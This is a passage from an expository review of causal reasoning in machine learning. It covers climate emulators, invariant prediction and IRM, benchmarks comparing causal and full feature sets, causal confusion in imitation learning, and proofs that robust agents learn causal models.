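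These results are hard to explain if the model only continues familiar weather patterns. But Hakim and Masanam chose the tests themselves, judged most results by their general form and did not run the same tests on a physics-based model. *Results from Idealized Testing of Machine Learning Atmosphere Models* (2026) repeated and extended the tests with several AI models. All adjusted the wind to the low pressure, but most produced unrealistic features in tests of how atmospheric waves grow. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from correcting one variable, such as temperature, during a forecast. In two of the four models tested, the correction improved the other variables in a physically sensible way.

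Current models also fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. Running the physical equations backwards fails quickly because small errors grow rapidly, but a network remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

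They trace both findings to training data that leave out small and fast processes. In a simplified system of equations, networks trained on every variable at every time step had rapidly growing errors and could not predict the past, both of which physics requires. Their forecasts were also about seven times less accurate than those of networks trained on less complete data. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances one hour at a time has more realistic error growth than the 24-hour version, but its forecasts remain skilful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. In both cases, as with the orbits, the model that resembled the mechanism more closely predicted less well.

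### Carbon dioxide and sea temperature

Climate emulators are similar networks that researchers use to simulate decades of climate. Some take both sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide concentration as inputs. The two rose together in the historical data, so a network can reproduce the warming without learning how much of it is due to each. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) points out that a network can even use the carbon dioxide concentration to infer the year, because it rises every year.

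Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, gave an emulator called ACE2-ERA5 the observed sea temperatures but held carbon dioxide constant. The emulator's warming over land disappeared. In a similar test, physics-based models kept about two thirds of their land warming, because warmer seas also warm the land.

Leaving out carbon dioxide removes this shortcut but not the general problem. Most of the emulators that Baxter and colleagues tested without it still predicted cooling in the upper atmosphere, although their inputs contained nothing that would cause it. Another emulator, cBottle-1-3, reproduced a regular reversal of the winds high above the equator with a correlation of 0.98 for the training years, but the correlation fell to −0.1 for the next ten years.

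*AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) raised the sea temperature by 2 and 4 degrees in several emulators, and their responses varied widely. Some emulators, including one that calculates large-scale air movements with physical equations, came fairly close to the response of a physics-based model. Others did not reproduce the extra warming over land.

Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, corrected an emulator of the ACE family by changing its training data. An earlier version had predicted that land would cool if the sea became 4 degrees warmer. The researchers used a physics-based model to produce nine new five-year simulations in which the sea warmed steadily while carbon dioxide jumped to a random level every 30 days. These interventions break the link between sea temperature and carbon dioxide. An emulator trained partly on these simulations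 predicted the response to the warmer sea with a typical error of 0.22 degrees. One trained on the same number of years without them was less accurate.

Nobody can randomize carbon dioxide levels in the real atmosphere, so this fix requires a simulator that already contains the mechanism. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) proposes using known physics instead of such simulations. In its method, carbon dioxide affects the emulator only through a fixed calculation of its effect on radiation.

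## Do predictors built on causes hold up better in new settings?

Suppose we want to predict people's fitness, Y, from how much they exercise, C, and from the fitness score on their sports watch, E:

- C := U₁, where U₁ has variance 1
- Y := C + U₂, where U₂ has variance 1
- E := Y + U₃, where U₃ has variance 0.25

Exercise (C) causes fitness, and the watch score (E) is an effect of fitness. The noise terms are independent and average 0. The best prediction of fitness from exercise alone is C, with a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from exercise and the watch score together is 0.2C + 0.8E, with an error of 0.2, because the watch measures fitness quite closely.

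Now suppose everyone switches to a brand of watch that gives fitter people lower scores, so that E := −Y + U₃. The second predictor is then off by 1.6U₁ + 1.8U₂ − 0.8U₃, and its mean squared error rises to 2.56 + 3.24 + 0.16 = 5.96. The first predictor's error stays at 1 because the new watch doesn't change how exercise produces fitness.

### What the theory guarantees

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) state the general result in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. The distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same under any intervention on the other variables, including the causes themselves, because these interventions don't change the equation for Y or the distribution of its noise. When the noise is additive, as in the example, a predictor that uses the right function of the direct causes therefore has the same mean squared error under all these interventions.

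The result holds under three conditions. The intervention must not change the equation for Y, so the result does not cover a drug that changes how people respond to exercise. No hidden variable can affect both Y and its causes. The predictor must also use all the direct causes of Y, because indirect causes may not be enough. For example, free time predicts fitness if people with more of it exercise more, but not in an army camp where everyone follows the same programme.

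Under these conditions, the causal predictor also has the lowest worst-case error. Take any predictor aC + bE, and suppose that someone sets exercise to c and the watch score to s. The mean squared error is then

1 + ((1 − a)c − bs)².

Unless a = 1 and b = 0, some choice of c and s makes this as large as we like.

But a new setting is rarely the worst case. If the new watch only adds a constant t to every score, the error of the predictor that uses both features is 0.2 + 0.64t². It stays below 1 until t reaches about 1.1, more than twice the standard deviation of the watch's noise. If people in the new setting differ more in how much they exercise, neither predictor gets worse. The theory is therefore a reason to rely on causes when the other features may change drastically, but it gives little guidance on which predictor will do better after a mild change.

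### Finding causes by comparing environments

Peters and colleagues also used the result in reverse, to look for causes. A relation that stays constant across environments can reveal a cause, as in the example of exercise and mood in two cities. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests whether each possible set of features has the same relation to Y in all environments. It then reports only the features that appear in every set that passes.

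Suppose we have data from a second city, where the variance of exercise is 4 and the variance of the watch's noise is 1. The table shows the best linear predictor for each set of features.

| Features | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| None | error 2 | error 5 |
| C | slope 1, error 1 | slope 1, error 1 |
| E | slope 0.89, error 0.22 | slope 0.83, error 0.83 |
| C and E | slopes 0.2 and 0.8, error 0.2 | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 |

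Only C passes, so the method correctly reports exercise as a cause. If the cities had differed only in their watches, fitness would have had the same distribution in both. The empty set would then have passed too, and because it contains no features, the method would have reported no causes.

The method is deliberately cautious so that, when its assumptions hold, the probability of naming any false cause stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. In simulations with 100 kinds of randomly generated linear models, Peters and colleagues found that it stayed within this limit, while every other method's error rate reached 40% or more. It was best at finding the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100 cases, and a method that relies on non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

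The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so the method can't search through the pixels of a photograph. A single pixel is also not a plausible cause of anything. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), in which a network learns its own features. Let Φ be the function that computes the features, w the classifier applied to them, and Rₖ the average loss in environment k. The aim is to

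minimise Σₖ Rₖ(w ∘ Φ), provided that w is the best classifier for the features Φ in every environment.

If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the best weight for the grass differs between the two countries, so a network that recognises cows by the grass violates the condition.

The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice IRM replaces it with a penalty. The network's output is multiplied by a number w, fixed at 1, and training minimises

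Σₖ [Rₖ(Φ) + λ (dRₖ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero if scaling the output slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. In the example, 0.2C + 0.8E has a derivative of 0 in the first city and 0.96 in the second, where its predictions vary too much. C has a derivative of 0 in both cities, but so does E − 0.5C, which is not a causal predictor. IRM selects C only because its errors add up to 2, compared with 2.5 for E − 0.5C.

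Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits in two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped. The colour of the digit matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. A network trained with ERM was right on 87.4% of the training images and 17.1% of the test images. A network trained with IRM was right on 70.8% and 66.9%. Because of the flipped labels, the best possible score without colour is 75%, and a network trained on grey images reached 73.0% in the test.

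### Why invariance is hard to learn

The digits have a single spurious feature, whose correlation with the label visibly changes between the training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed the case of many spurious features. In their model, the average of each feature depends on the label. For some features this relationship is the same in every environment, and for the others it varies. The network receives only a mixture of the two kinds. Rosenfeld and colleagues assumed unlimited data from each environment, so that any failure would be due to the objective.

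If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more environments than spurious dimensions. With fewer environments, its solution relies on spurious features. Some predictor that uses only spurious features then satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training loss than the invariant one. Photographs may well contain thousands of spurious features, and few data sets come from that many environments.

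For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor can almost perfectly satisfy the IRM objective yet behave like the ERM solution on nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different environment. On inputs that resemble the training data, it behaves like the invariant predictor. If the spurious correlations are reversed in the new environment, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof does not show that gradient descent finds such predictors, but it does show that a low IRM loss does not guarantee success in new settings, which IRM was designed to achieve.

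Tests on more realistic data were also disappointing. Domain generalisation is the problem of predicting well in environments that contributed no training data. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who had proposed IRM, ran a large comparison of methods for this problem on image data sets. The methods included IRM and risk extrapolation, which penalises differences in loss between environments. Nastl and Hardt report in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* that no method systematically beat ERM, and that a 2023 benchmark found much the same for tabular data.

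These benchmarks compare training methods, and a method might fail only because it doesn't find the causes. They don't show whether a predictor given the causes directly would do better.

### Sixteen tasks with hand-picked causes

Nastl and Hardt tested this in 2024 on 16 prediction tasks, such as whether a person has diabetes, is unemployed, receives food stamps or votes. Each data set came with a division into environments. For diabetes, for example, the environments were racial groups. The features were items such as age or education, so the researchers could use published research to judge how each one relates to the outcome. They sorted them as follows:

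- Causal features almost certainly affect the outcome, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- Arguably causal features include all of these, plus features that plausibly affect the outcome or that both affect it and respond to it.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

They classed four of the 25 features for diabetes as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Seventeen were arguably causal, including obesity, which can lead to diabetes but can also result from insulin treatment. Six were anti-causal, including high blood pressure and heart disease.

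For each set of features, the researchers trained many kinds of model, including decision-tree ensembles and neural networks. They chose the models' settings using only data from the training environments. They trained about 510,000 models in total for the main results and robustness checks.

In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training environments and the new one. Models limited to the arguably causal features came second, and those limited to the causal features came last. In seven tasks, models limited to causal features did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

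Nastl and Hardt also did not find that models using only causal features lose less accuracy when the setting changes. The theory might lead us to expect this even if those models are less accurate overall. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less for models with all the features than for models with only causal ones. Causal features had the smaller drop in just one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the model had predicted only the most common answer. In 15 tasks, the drops for all features and for arguably causal features were indistinguishable.

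Adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had such features. This was surprising because predictors that used only the anti-causal features did no better than a constant answer in the training environments, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment.

Automatic methods did not make the causal approach more successful. On the eight tasks with enough training environments to use them, IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. The researchers ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it classed features as causes in only one. Another algorithm, which uses patterns of independence, listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it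 is more plausibly a result.

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the findings. They removed causal features one at a time, added other features to the arguably causal ones, and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none of these sets predicted better than the full set in the new environment. The exceptions all came from a task that predicts whether students answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved the predictions. That skill is clearly a cause of the result, so these exceptions don't support the case for causal predictors.

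They suggest that different environments may contain much the same kinds of people in different proportions. If people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome everywhere, the best predictor for one environment is also the best for the others, whether or not its features are causes.

### Had the causes themselves shifted?

The theorem requires that the relation between the causes and the outcome stays the same. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue that it changed in these data. They examined the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage: income, public health coverage and voting. Plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix showed how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between environments. Many of the largest changes were in features classed as causal or arguably causal,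 such as place of birth and race in the income task. For many of the features in neither class, the relation changed little or not at all.

If so, the supposed causes were the less stable features, which would explain why adding the others helped. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were misclassified or there were hidden confounders. There are two other possible explanations. The theorem concerns all the direct causes together, so the relation between a single cause and the outcome can change just because the other causes are distributed differently. The mechanism itself may also vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but much less so in California.

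Machlanski and colleagues used simulated data to show that a model using only causes can do better. The outcome depended on one causal feature and several others. The model that used only the cause did better when the contribution of the others changed sign in the test data, but the model with all the features did better when that contribution stayed the same. The simulation illustrates the theory but doesn't show which case is more common in practice. In the 16 tasks, where the changes were real, using all the features worked better.

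The reply therefore does more to explain the result than to overturn it. It defends the theorem, whose conditions probably did not hold in these data. But someone who wants to predict income in another state can't rely on the theorem if its conditions fail there, and usually can't check them in advance.

### Hidden confounders and their traces

A hidden confounder can change the relation between a cause and its outcome from one setting to another. Suppose that the age at which a person starts sport, H, is not recorded but affects both exercise, C, and fitness, Y, with C := H + U₁ and Y := C + H + U₂. If H and both noise terms are independent and have variance 1, the best slope for predicting fitness from exercise is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, although the effect of exercise is 1. In another city where H has variance 4, the best slope is 1 + 4/5 = 1.8, although the effect of exercise is still 1.

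*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) argues that this is why ERM and non-causal features do so well. A feature that neither causes the outcome nor results from it may still carry information about a hidden confounder, as sunglasses did about the weather in the ice cream example. Including such a feature makes the relation between the features and the outcome more stable. In the paper's simulations, adding more such features reduced the error in new environments.

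They also retested eight tabular data sets with Nastl and Hardt's three sets of features. The table shows average accuracy in the new environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network with ERM | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

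The narrow causal sets again did worst with every method. But with three of the five methods, including the ordinary neural network, the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set of features. The differences are small, and the figures average over random settings of each method instead of using the best ones. This averaging may also have lowered the scores of IRM and risk extrapolation. The results suggest that using every available feature beats a very short list of causes more consistently than it beats the broader set of arguably causal features.

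The evidence that hidden confounders were responsible is indirect. Reddy and colleagues measured how the features, the outcome and the relation between them changed between environments, and found all three kinds of change in every data set. A shift in a hidden confounder would produce this pattern, but so would a change in the mechanism, such as a difference between American states' rules on who can receive food stamps.

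### When causal knowledge helps

Some later results are more favourable to using causes. *CAFE* (2026) presents a system that constructs new features for tabular data, using an approximate causal structure as a soft guide. When the researchers altered the inputs but kept the mechanisms fixed, the situation in which the theory predicts an advantage, its performance fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest systems guided by correlations. On American census data, where nobody controlled the changes, it kept 91% to 95% of its performance when tested on other states or a later year. One of the correlation-based systems did worse than the original features in two of these three tests. Causal knowledge may therefore be more useful for deciding how to combine features than which to throw away.

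Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, calculate how large a change has to be before discarding features pays off. In their example, a disease has two causes and two symptoms, and all the noise terms have variance 1. In the new population, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, while the other symptom keeps its relation to the disease. The mean squared errors are:

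- both causes: 1
- both causes and the stable symptom: 1/2
- all four features: 1/3 + t²/9

The predictor that uses every feature has the lowest error until t reaches about 1.2, and it beats the predictor that uses only the two causes until t is about 2.4. Its error then grows without limit as t increases. For large shifts, the best predictor uses the two causes and the stable symptom, which halves the error compared with using the causes alone. This fits the finding that anti-causal features can help in a new environment.

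A predictor based on only some of the causes can do worse than one built without knowing any of them. If the training environments differ only in the first cause, invariant causal prediction selects only that one. A predictor based on that cause has an error of 2 + t², because it misses the shift in the second cause. This error is larger than that of the predictor with all four features, whatever the size of the shift.

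If we don't know how large the shift will be, a few labelled examples from the new population can show which model to use. Kostin and colleagues train one linear model for each plausible set of features on the original data, then use the new examples to reject the models that predict badly. Like refitting a network's last layer, this needs far less new data than training from scratch. The number of examples required is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in error between the good and bad models, and they proved that no method can reliably succeed with many fewer. Large shifts create large gaps, so the method needs the fewest examples when causal knowledge matters most. In simulations of the disease example, the method chose well with eight new examples after small and large shifts, but less well after medium ones.

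The same work shows how hard it can be to obtain the causal knowledge. In a data set on the activity of ten genes, with many unobserved influences, invariant causal prediction accepted no set of features, so the researchers had to consider all 512 possible sets.

### Predicting fitness and improving it

The results on tabular data weaken the claim that a model must rely on causes to predict well in new settings. When the change in setting is moderate, such as from one American state or group of patients to another, models that use more features have usually predicted better than models that use only known causes. But these predictions were about people whom nobody had tried to influence, so the results aren't evidence against the claim that choosing an intervention requires knowledge of causes.

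One more unit of exercise raises fitness by 1, while changing the watch score has no effect on it. A coach who used the predictor 0.2C + 0.8E as a guide to improving fitness would conclude that one more unit of exercise raises fitness by only 0.2 and that adding one point to the watch score raises it by 0.8. This advice would be wrong even in the original setting, where the predictor's error is a fifth of the causal predictor's.

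## Do more data, larger models or the chance to act cure causal confusion?

The coach in the fitness example went wrong by using a prediction to choose an action. Systems that learn by imitation routinely do the same. In behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, developers record what an expert saw and did, train a network to predict the expert's actions, and then let the network act on its own predictions.

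*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings of an expert driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, while the other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the expert's actions well, but only the second drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on.

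A rough calculation shows how little this mistake lowers accuracy on the recordings. Suppose the expert brakes for 20 consecutive frames out of every 200, and the light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so its accuracy is 99%. But a car that starts with the light off and follows this rule will never brake. With ten times as many frames per second, the rule would still make two mistakes, but out of 2,000 frames, so its accuracy would rise to 99.9%.

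### When more information makes an imitator worse

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: getting a car out of a valley (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and three Atari video games. In one version of each task, the network's input included its previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. The other version left out the previous action. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

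All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on new recordings. When the networks had to act, those that were given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them. In Pong, including the previous action improved the predictions but lowered the score.

De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result, which used a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not, but it drove only about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions.

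### Finding the causes by trying them out

To repair this, de Haan and colleagues looked for the inputs that actually cause the expert's actions. With n inputs, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ possibilities. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a single network to imitate the expert with many different selections of inputs. For each training example, blank out a random selection and tell the network which inputs are missing.
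2. Choose a selection, let the network play one round with it, and record the total reward.
3. Use linear regression to estimate how much each input adds to the reward, and choose selections with a higher predicted reward more often.
4. After enough rounds, keep the best selection.

The second step is an intervention because the network now drives. Its own decisions turn the brake light on and off, so the light no longer carries information about what the expert saw. The paper's version of Pong had 30 inputs, which allow about a billion possible selections, but the regression keeps the search manageable by estimating only one weight per input.

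In MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the true causes after tens of rounds and scored nearly as well as networks that had never seen the previous action. Another method that learns by practising needed about 1,500 rounds to do as well on Hopper. The first method also improved scores in all three Atari games, and in two it matched the networks that had never seen the previous action.

In a second version of the method, de Haan and colleagues asked the expert what to do in situations where the different selections disagreed most. This worked for the two simpler tasks but not for the Atari games. Both versions need inputs that correspond to separate things in the world, and scores got worse when the inputs of MountainCar were mixed together. De Haan and colleagues had also added the misleading input themselves, so these tasks are simpler than real driving.

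### Larger models and more hours of play

Unlike the repair, which requires practice or an expert, scaling up requires only more recordings and a bigger network. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) tested whether scaling up is enough. They work for Player2, which is developing the game-playing agent they studied, but they have published the data, code and trained models.

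They began with a toy version of the brake light. The input has five features: whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on in the previous step, and three random values. The expert always brakes for obstacles and never otherwise. Because obstacles last for several steps, the light usually matches the right action. The measure of causality is

c = log p(brake ∣ obstacle, light off) − log p(brake ∣ no obstacle, light on).

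The value c is positive if the network is more likely to brake for an obstacle than for the light. A network that brakes for the obstacle with 90% probability and for the light with 10% has a c of 2.2, and one with these figures reversed has a c of −2.2. All the networks with nonlinear layers learned to brake for the obstacle, and deeper ones learned this faster.

A linear network made no progress, although a linear rule can solve the task. This is puzzling because the four combinations of obstacle and light are like the earlier cows and camels on grass and sand, so the theorem of Soudry and colleagues predicts that gradient descent will eventually give the light almost no weight. The difference may arise because the theorem assumes small steps calculated from all the data, while Yue and colleagues adjusted the weights after every example.

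The measure also conflates causality with confidence. Among networks that always brake for the obstacle, c is 4.6 for one that brakes for the light 1% of the time and 9.2 for one that does so 0.01% of the time, though both have learned the right rule. Some of deeper networks' advantage may therefore come from becoming confident sooner.

The full-scale agent plays 3D games such as *Doom* and *Quake* from the pixels on the screen. Experienced players recorded more than 8,300 hours of play in over 40 games, at 20 frames per second. To compare models and datasets of different sizes, Yue and colleagues used about 7,000 of these hours. They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion weights on 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100% of this data.

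The agent receives its earlier key presses and mouse movements as well as the screen. This makes its play more like a human's, but it also lets the agent predict the next action by repeating the last one. To measure how much a model relies on the screen, Yue and colleagues replaced about half the frames in a sequence with frames from other scenes in the same game and left the actions unchanged. Their causality score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after this change, summed over many sequences. It is zero if the predictions stay the same and grows as they differ more.

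The score generally rose with the size of the model and the amount of data, except when there was very little data. The models' depth did not rise steadily with their size. The 300-million-parameter model had 20 layers and the 600-million-parameter model had only 9, so the experiment doesn't confirm the toy result about depth.

### What the causality score measures

A higher score means that a model's predictions depend more on the picture. This is progress for an agent that tends to repeat its last action, but the picture contains the effects of the agent's actions as well as their causes. For example, an agent might keep shooting because it sees the flash of its own gun, which is the same as the brake-light mistake. Replacing the frames would remove the flash and change the agent's predictions, so this mistake would raise the score.

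Confidence affects this measure too. Suppose a model gives an action a probability of 60%, and replacing the frames reduces this to 40%. If the only alternative is not to take the action, the divergence is 0.08. For a drop from 95% to 5%, it is 2.65, although the more likely choice flips in both cases. Yue and colleagues found that the score kept rising even after a model had started to overfit and its predictions for new recordings had stopped improving, which growing confidence could explain.

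Actual play is a better test, because the agent's mistakes then become part of its input. In a simple racing game, the largest model averaged 36.8 seconds per lap and the smallest 41.1. In a simple shooting game, their scores were nearly equal. People who watched recordings without knowing which model was playing preferred the larger models.

Some of the training data also came from human intervention rather than passive recording. When an earlier version of the agent got stuck, a person took over and steered it back. These corrections made up less than 1% of the data, but they showed the model how to recover from its own mistakes, which ordinary recordings of experts rarely do.

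### Image-text models and backgrounds

Models that learn from pictures and captions on the web have seen far more data than the game-playing agent. The evidence is mixed on whether scale alone stops them from relying on backgrounds. Networks pretrained on larger collections of pictures usually did better on Waterbirds and on distorted photographs. But railway tracks still lead CLIP to answer "locomotive", and 15 later models, including GPT-4o and o3, did worse than random guessing on pictures chosen for their misleading contexts. Developers have released much stronger models since. These comparisons also don't isolate scale, because the models differ in design and data as well as size.

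Adding more pictures from the same source makes exceptions, such as tracks without a train, harder to memorise, but doesn't change their share of the data. Tracks are still good evidence of a train when the train is blurred or far away, so a model that minimises its average error will keep using them.

The causality score would not detect this problem. A model that looks only at the tracks depends entirely on the picture.

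### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Even a perfect predictor can fail when it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert that leave out this knowledge learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

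Both are correct predictions about the expert. But if the model now picks a box itself, it will still expect the prize with certainty, although its real chance is 50%. In the notation for interventions,

P(prize ∣ box 1) = 1, but P(prize ∣ do(box 1)) = ½.

The prize's location is a confounder because it affects both the expert's choice and what is in the opened box. The expert's choice is evidence about the location, but the model's own choice is not.

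Over several rounds, the error can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice between five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best. The table shows how one try changes the odds that the best machine is the chosen one rather than a particular other one.

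| Result | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out | × 18 | × 3 |
| Does not pay out | × 2 | ÷ 3 |

When a machine does not pay out, the odds that it is the best one fall to a third. But the expert is six times more likely to choose the best machine than any particular other one. A model that mistakes its own choice for the expert's therefore also multiplies the odds by six, so they double overall. Every try makes the model more confident in the machine it chose, whether or not the machine pays out.

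In one simulated run, such a model chose the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs of this kind. In the three runs where it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines and came to prefer the best one. Ortega and colleagues calculated all the probabilities exactly, so more training data or a larger network would not have prevented the error.

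The same can happen when a language model continues its own text. The people who wrote its training texts often knew things they did not state. If the model guesses a fact, it may then treat the guess as if a knowledgeable person had written it, and build on it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the input reveals what the expert knew. For example, if the model can see the prize through the lid of the box, it gets no new information about the prize from its own choice.

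One proposed way to avoid the error in training is to let the model act while an expert who knows the hidden facts watches. After each action, the expert reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on how well the model predicted that answer. A fixed set of recordings can't replace the expert. If the expert in a recording opened box 1 and the model chooses box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Other recordings show the expert opening box 2, but only when the prize was there.

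### Learning from a player who sees more

Reinforcement learning trains a system to increase its reward rather than to imitate, but it has the same problem if the system learns from someone else's actions. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) created a version of Pong in which the learner watches an expert program but can't see the opponent. The expert hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre seem to the learner to work very well.

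Standard deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each action, did not learn to play well from these recordings. Acting in the game removes the misleading correlation, but a network that played without seeing the opponent also did not learn to play well, because it still lacked that information.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the learning rule to assume the worst about whatever the recordings leave open. For a single shot, the cautious estimate is

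P(shot) × average reward in the recordings + (1 − P(shot)) × lowest possible reward,

where P(shot) is how often the expert chose that shot in the situation the learner sees. Suppose that rewards range from −1 to 1, and that the expert played to the centre 20% of the time and always won the point. The cautious estimate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. For another shot, which the expert played 70% of the time with an average reward of 0.2, it is −0.16. The recorded averages favour the centre, but the cautious estimate favours the other shot. In the twelve Atari games they tested, this method consistently beat the standard one when the expert could see more than the learner.

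### Does fine-tuning remove the confusion or replace it?

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further, or fine-tune it, on data closer to its intended use. Kirk and Krueger feared that if fine-tuning also minimises average prediction error, the model may just learn the correlations of its new setting.

Their ice cream example shows how this could happen. Suppose that people in both the sunny and cloudy towns wear shorts 80% of the time when the sun is out and 30% of the time when it isn't. The table gives the chance that a person buys an ice cream.

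| | Sunny town | Cloudy town |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose shorts | 77.0% | 38.0% |
| People who chose trousers | 44.5% | 26.7% |
| People whose clothes someone else chose | 64.0% | 30.6% |

Shorts don't change the chance in either town, but in the predictions of a model trained in the sunny town, they would appear to raise it by 32.5 points. After fine-tuning on records from the cloudy town, the model's predictions there would be correct, but shorts would still appear to raise the chance by 11.3 points.

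Now suppose that the model itself chooses people's clothes at random during fine-tuning and sees what they buy. In the cloudy town, it will find a rate of 30.6% for both shorts and trousers. The rate would be different in the sunny town, but the clothes would still make no difference. Kirk and Krueger agreed that training online, in the setting where the model will act, would be better than more passive data, but left open whether it would be enough.

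The fine-tuning results on images and language fit this account. The small vision-language model that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned got better at types of misleading picture it had not trained on. BERT improved on some new types of sentence after training on McCoy and colleagues' extra pairs. In both cases, the researchers chose the new data to contradict the shortcut, whereas the shortcut may still work in ordinary data collected in a new place.

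Acting helps an agent learn only about the things its actions change. A delivery robot that practises in buildings where every lift has a red door will learn a lot about its own movements. But unless it sometimes meets a lift with a door of another colour, or a red door without a lift, its practice gives it no reason to stop using red doors to find lifts.

### What a robust agent must have learned

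If an agent copes with enough changes of this kind, we can draw a conclusion about what it knows. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that such an agent must have learned at least an approximate causal model of its environment. They measure success by regret, which is how much less reward the agent can expect than the best possible agent would get. The main assumptions are:

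- The agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that determine its reward. This holds for labelling an X-ray but not for driving a car.
- No single way of acting is best under all conditions. Otherwise the agent could succeed without knowing anything about the environment.
- The agent knows what has changed and has to respond without further training.
- Its regret stays low after any local intervention on any variable in the environment, including variables it can't see, and after any random mixture of these interventions. A local intervention sets a variable or changes it by a fixed rule, such as adding 2, without regard to the other variables.

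If the regret is zero, the agent's choices determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the reward. If the regret is small, they determine an approximate model, which has errors roughly proportional to the regret and may omit weak causal links. There are exceptions, such as when a variable affects only the spread of the reward, not its average, but they depend on exact coincidences that have zero probability of occurring in an environment drawn at random.

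The proof shows how to read the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose that an agent has to forecast whether someone will buy an ice cream and gets a reward if it is right. The true chance is 90% in sunshine. We tell the agent that with probability q we will make the sun shine, and that otherwise we will prevent the purchase. The chance of a purchase is then 0.9q, so the best forecast changes from "no" to "yes" when

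0.9q = 0.5, or q ≈ 0.56.

Someone who does not know the 90% figure can find it by trying different values of q. If the agent changes its forecast at 0.56, the chance in sunshine must be 0.5 / 0.56 ≈ 0.9. Similar tests would show a 25% chance without sunshine, so the sun affects the purchase. If the agent's forecasts stay the same when we also choose what the person wears, the agent has learned that shorts have no effect of their own.

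The method then moves back to the causes of those causes, using the agent's forecasts about ice cream to work out what it knows about the weather. Suppose we bring in clouds instead of setting the sun directly, and the agent's choices imply a 38% chance of a purchase. We already know the chance is 25% without sunshine and 90% with it, so the agent must expect the sun to shine (0.38 − 0.25) / 0.65 = 20% of the time under those clouds.

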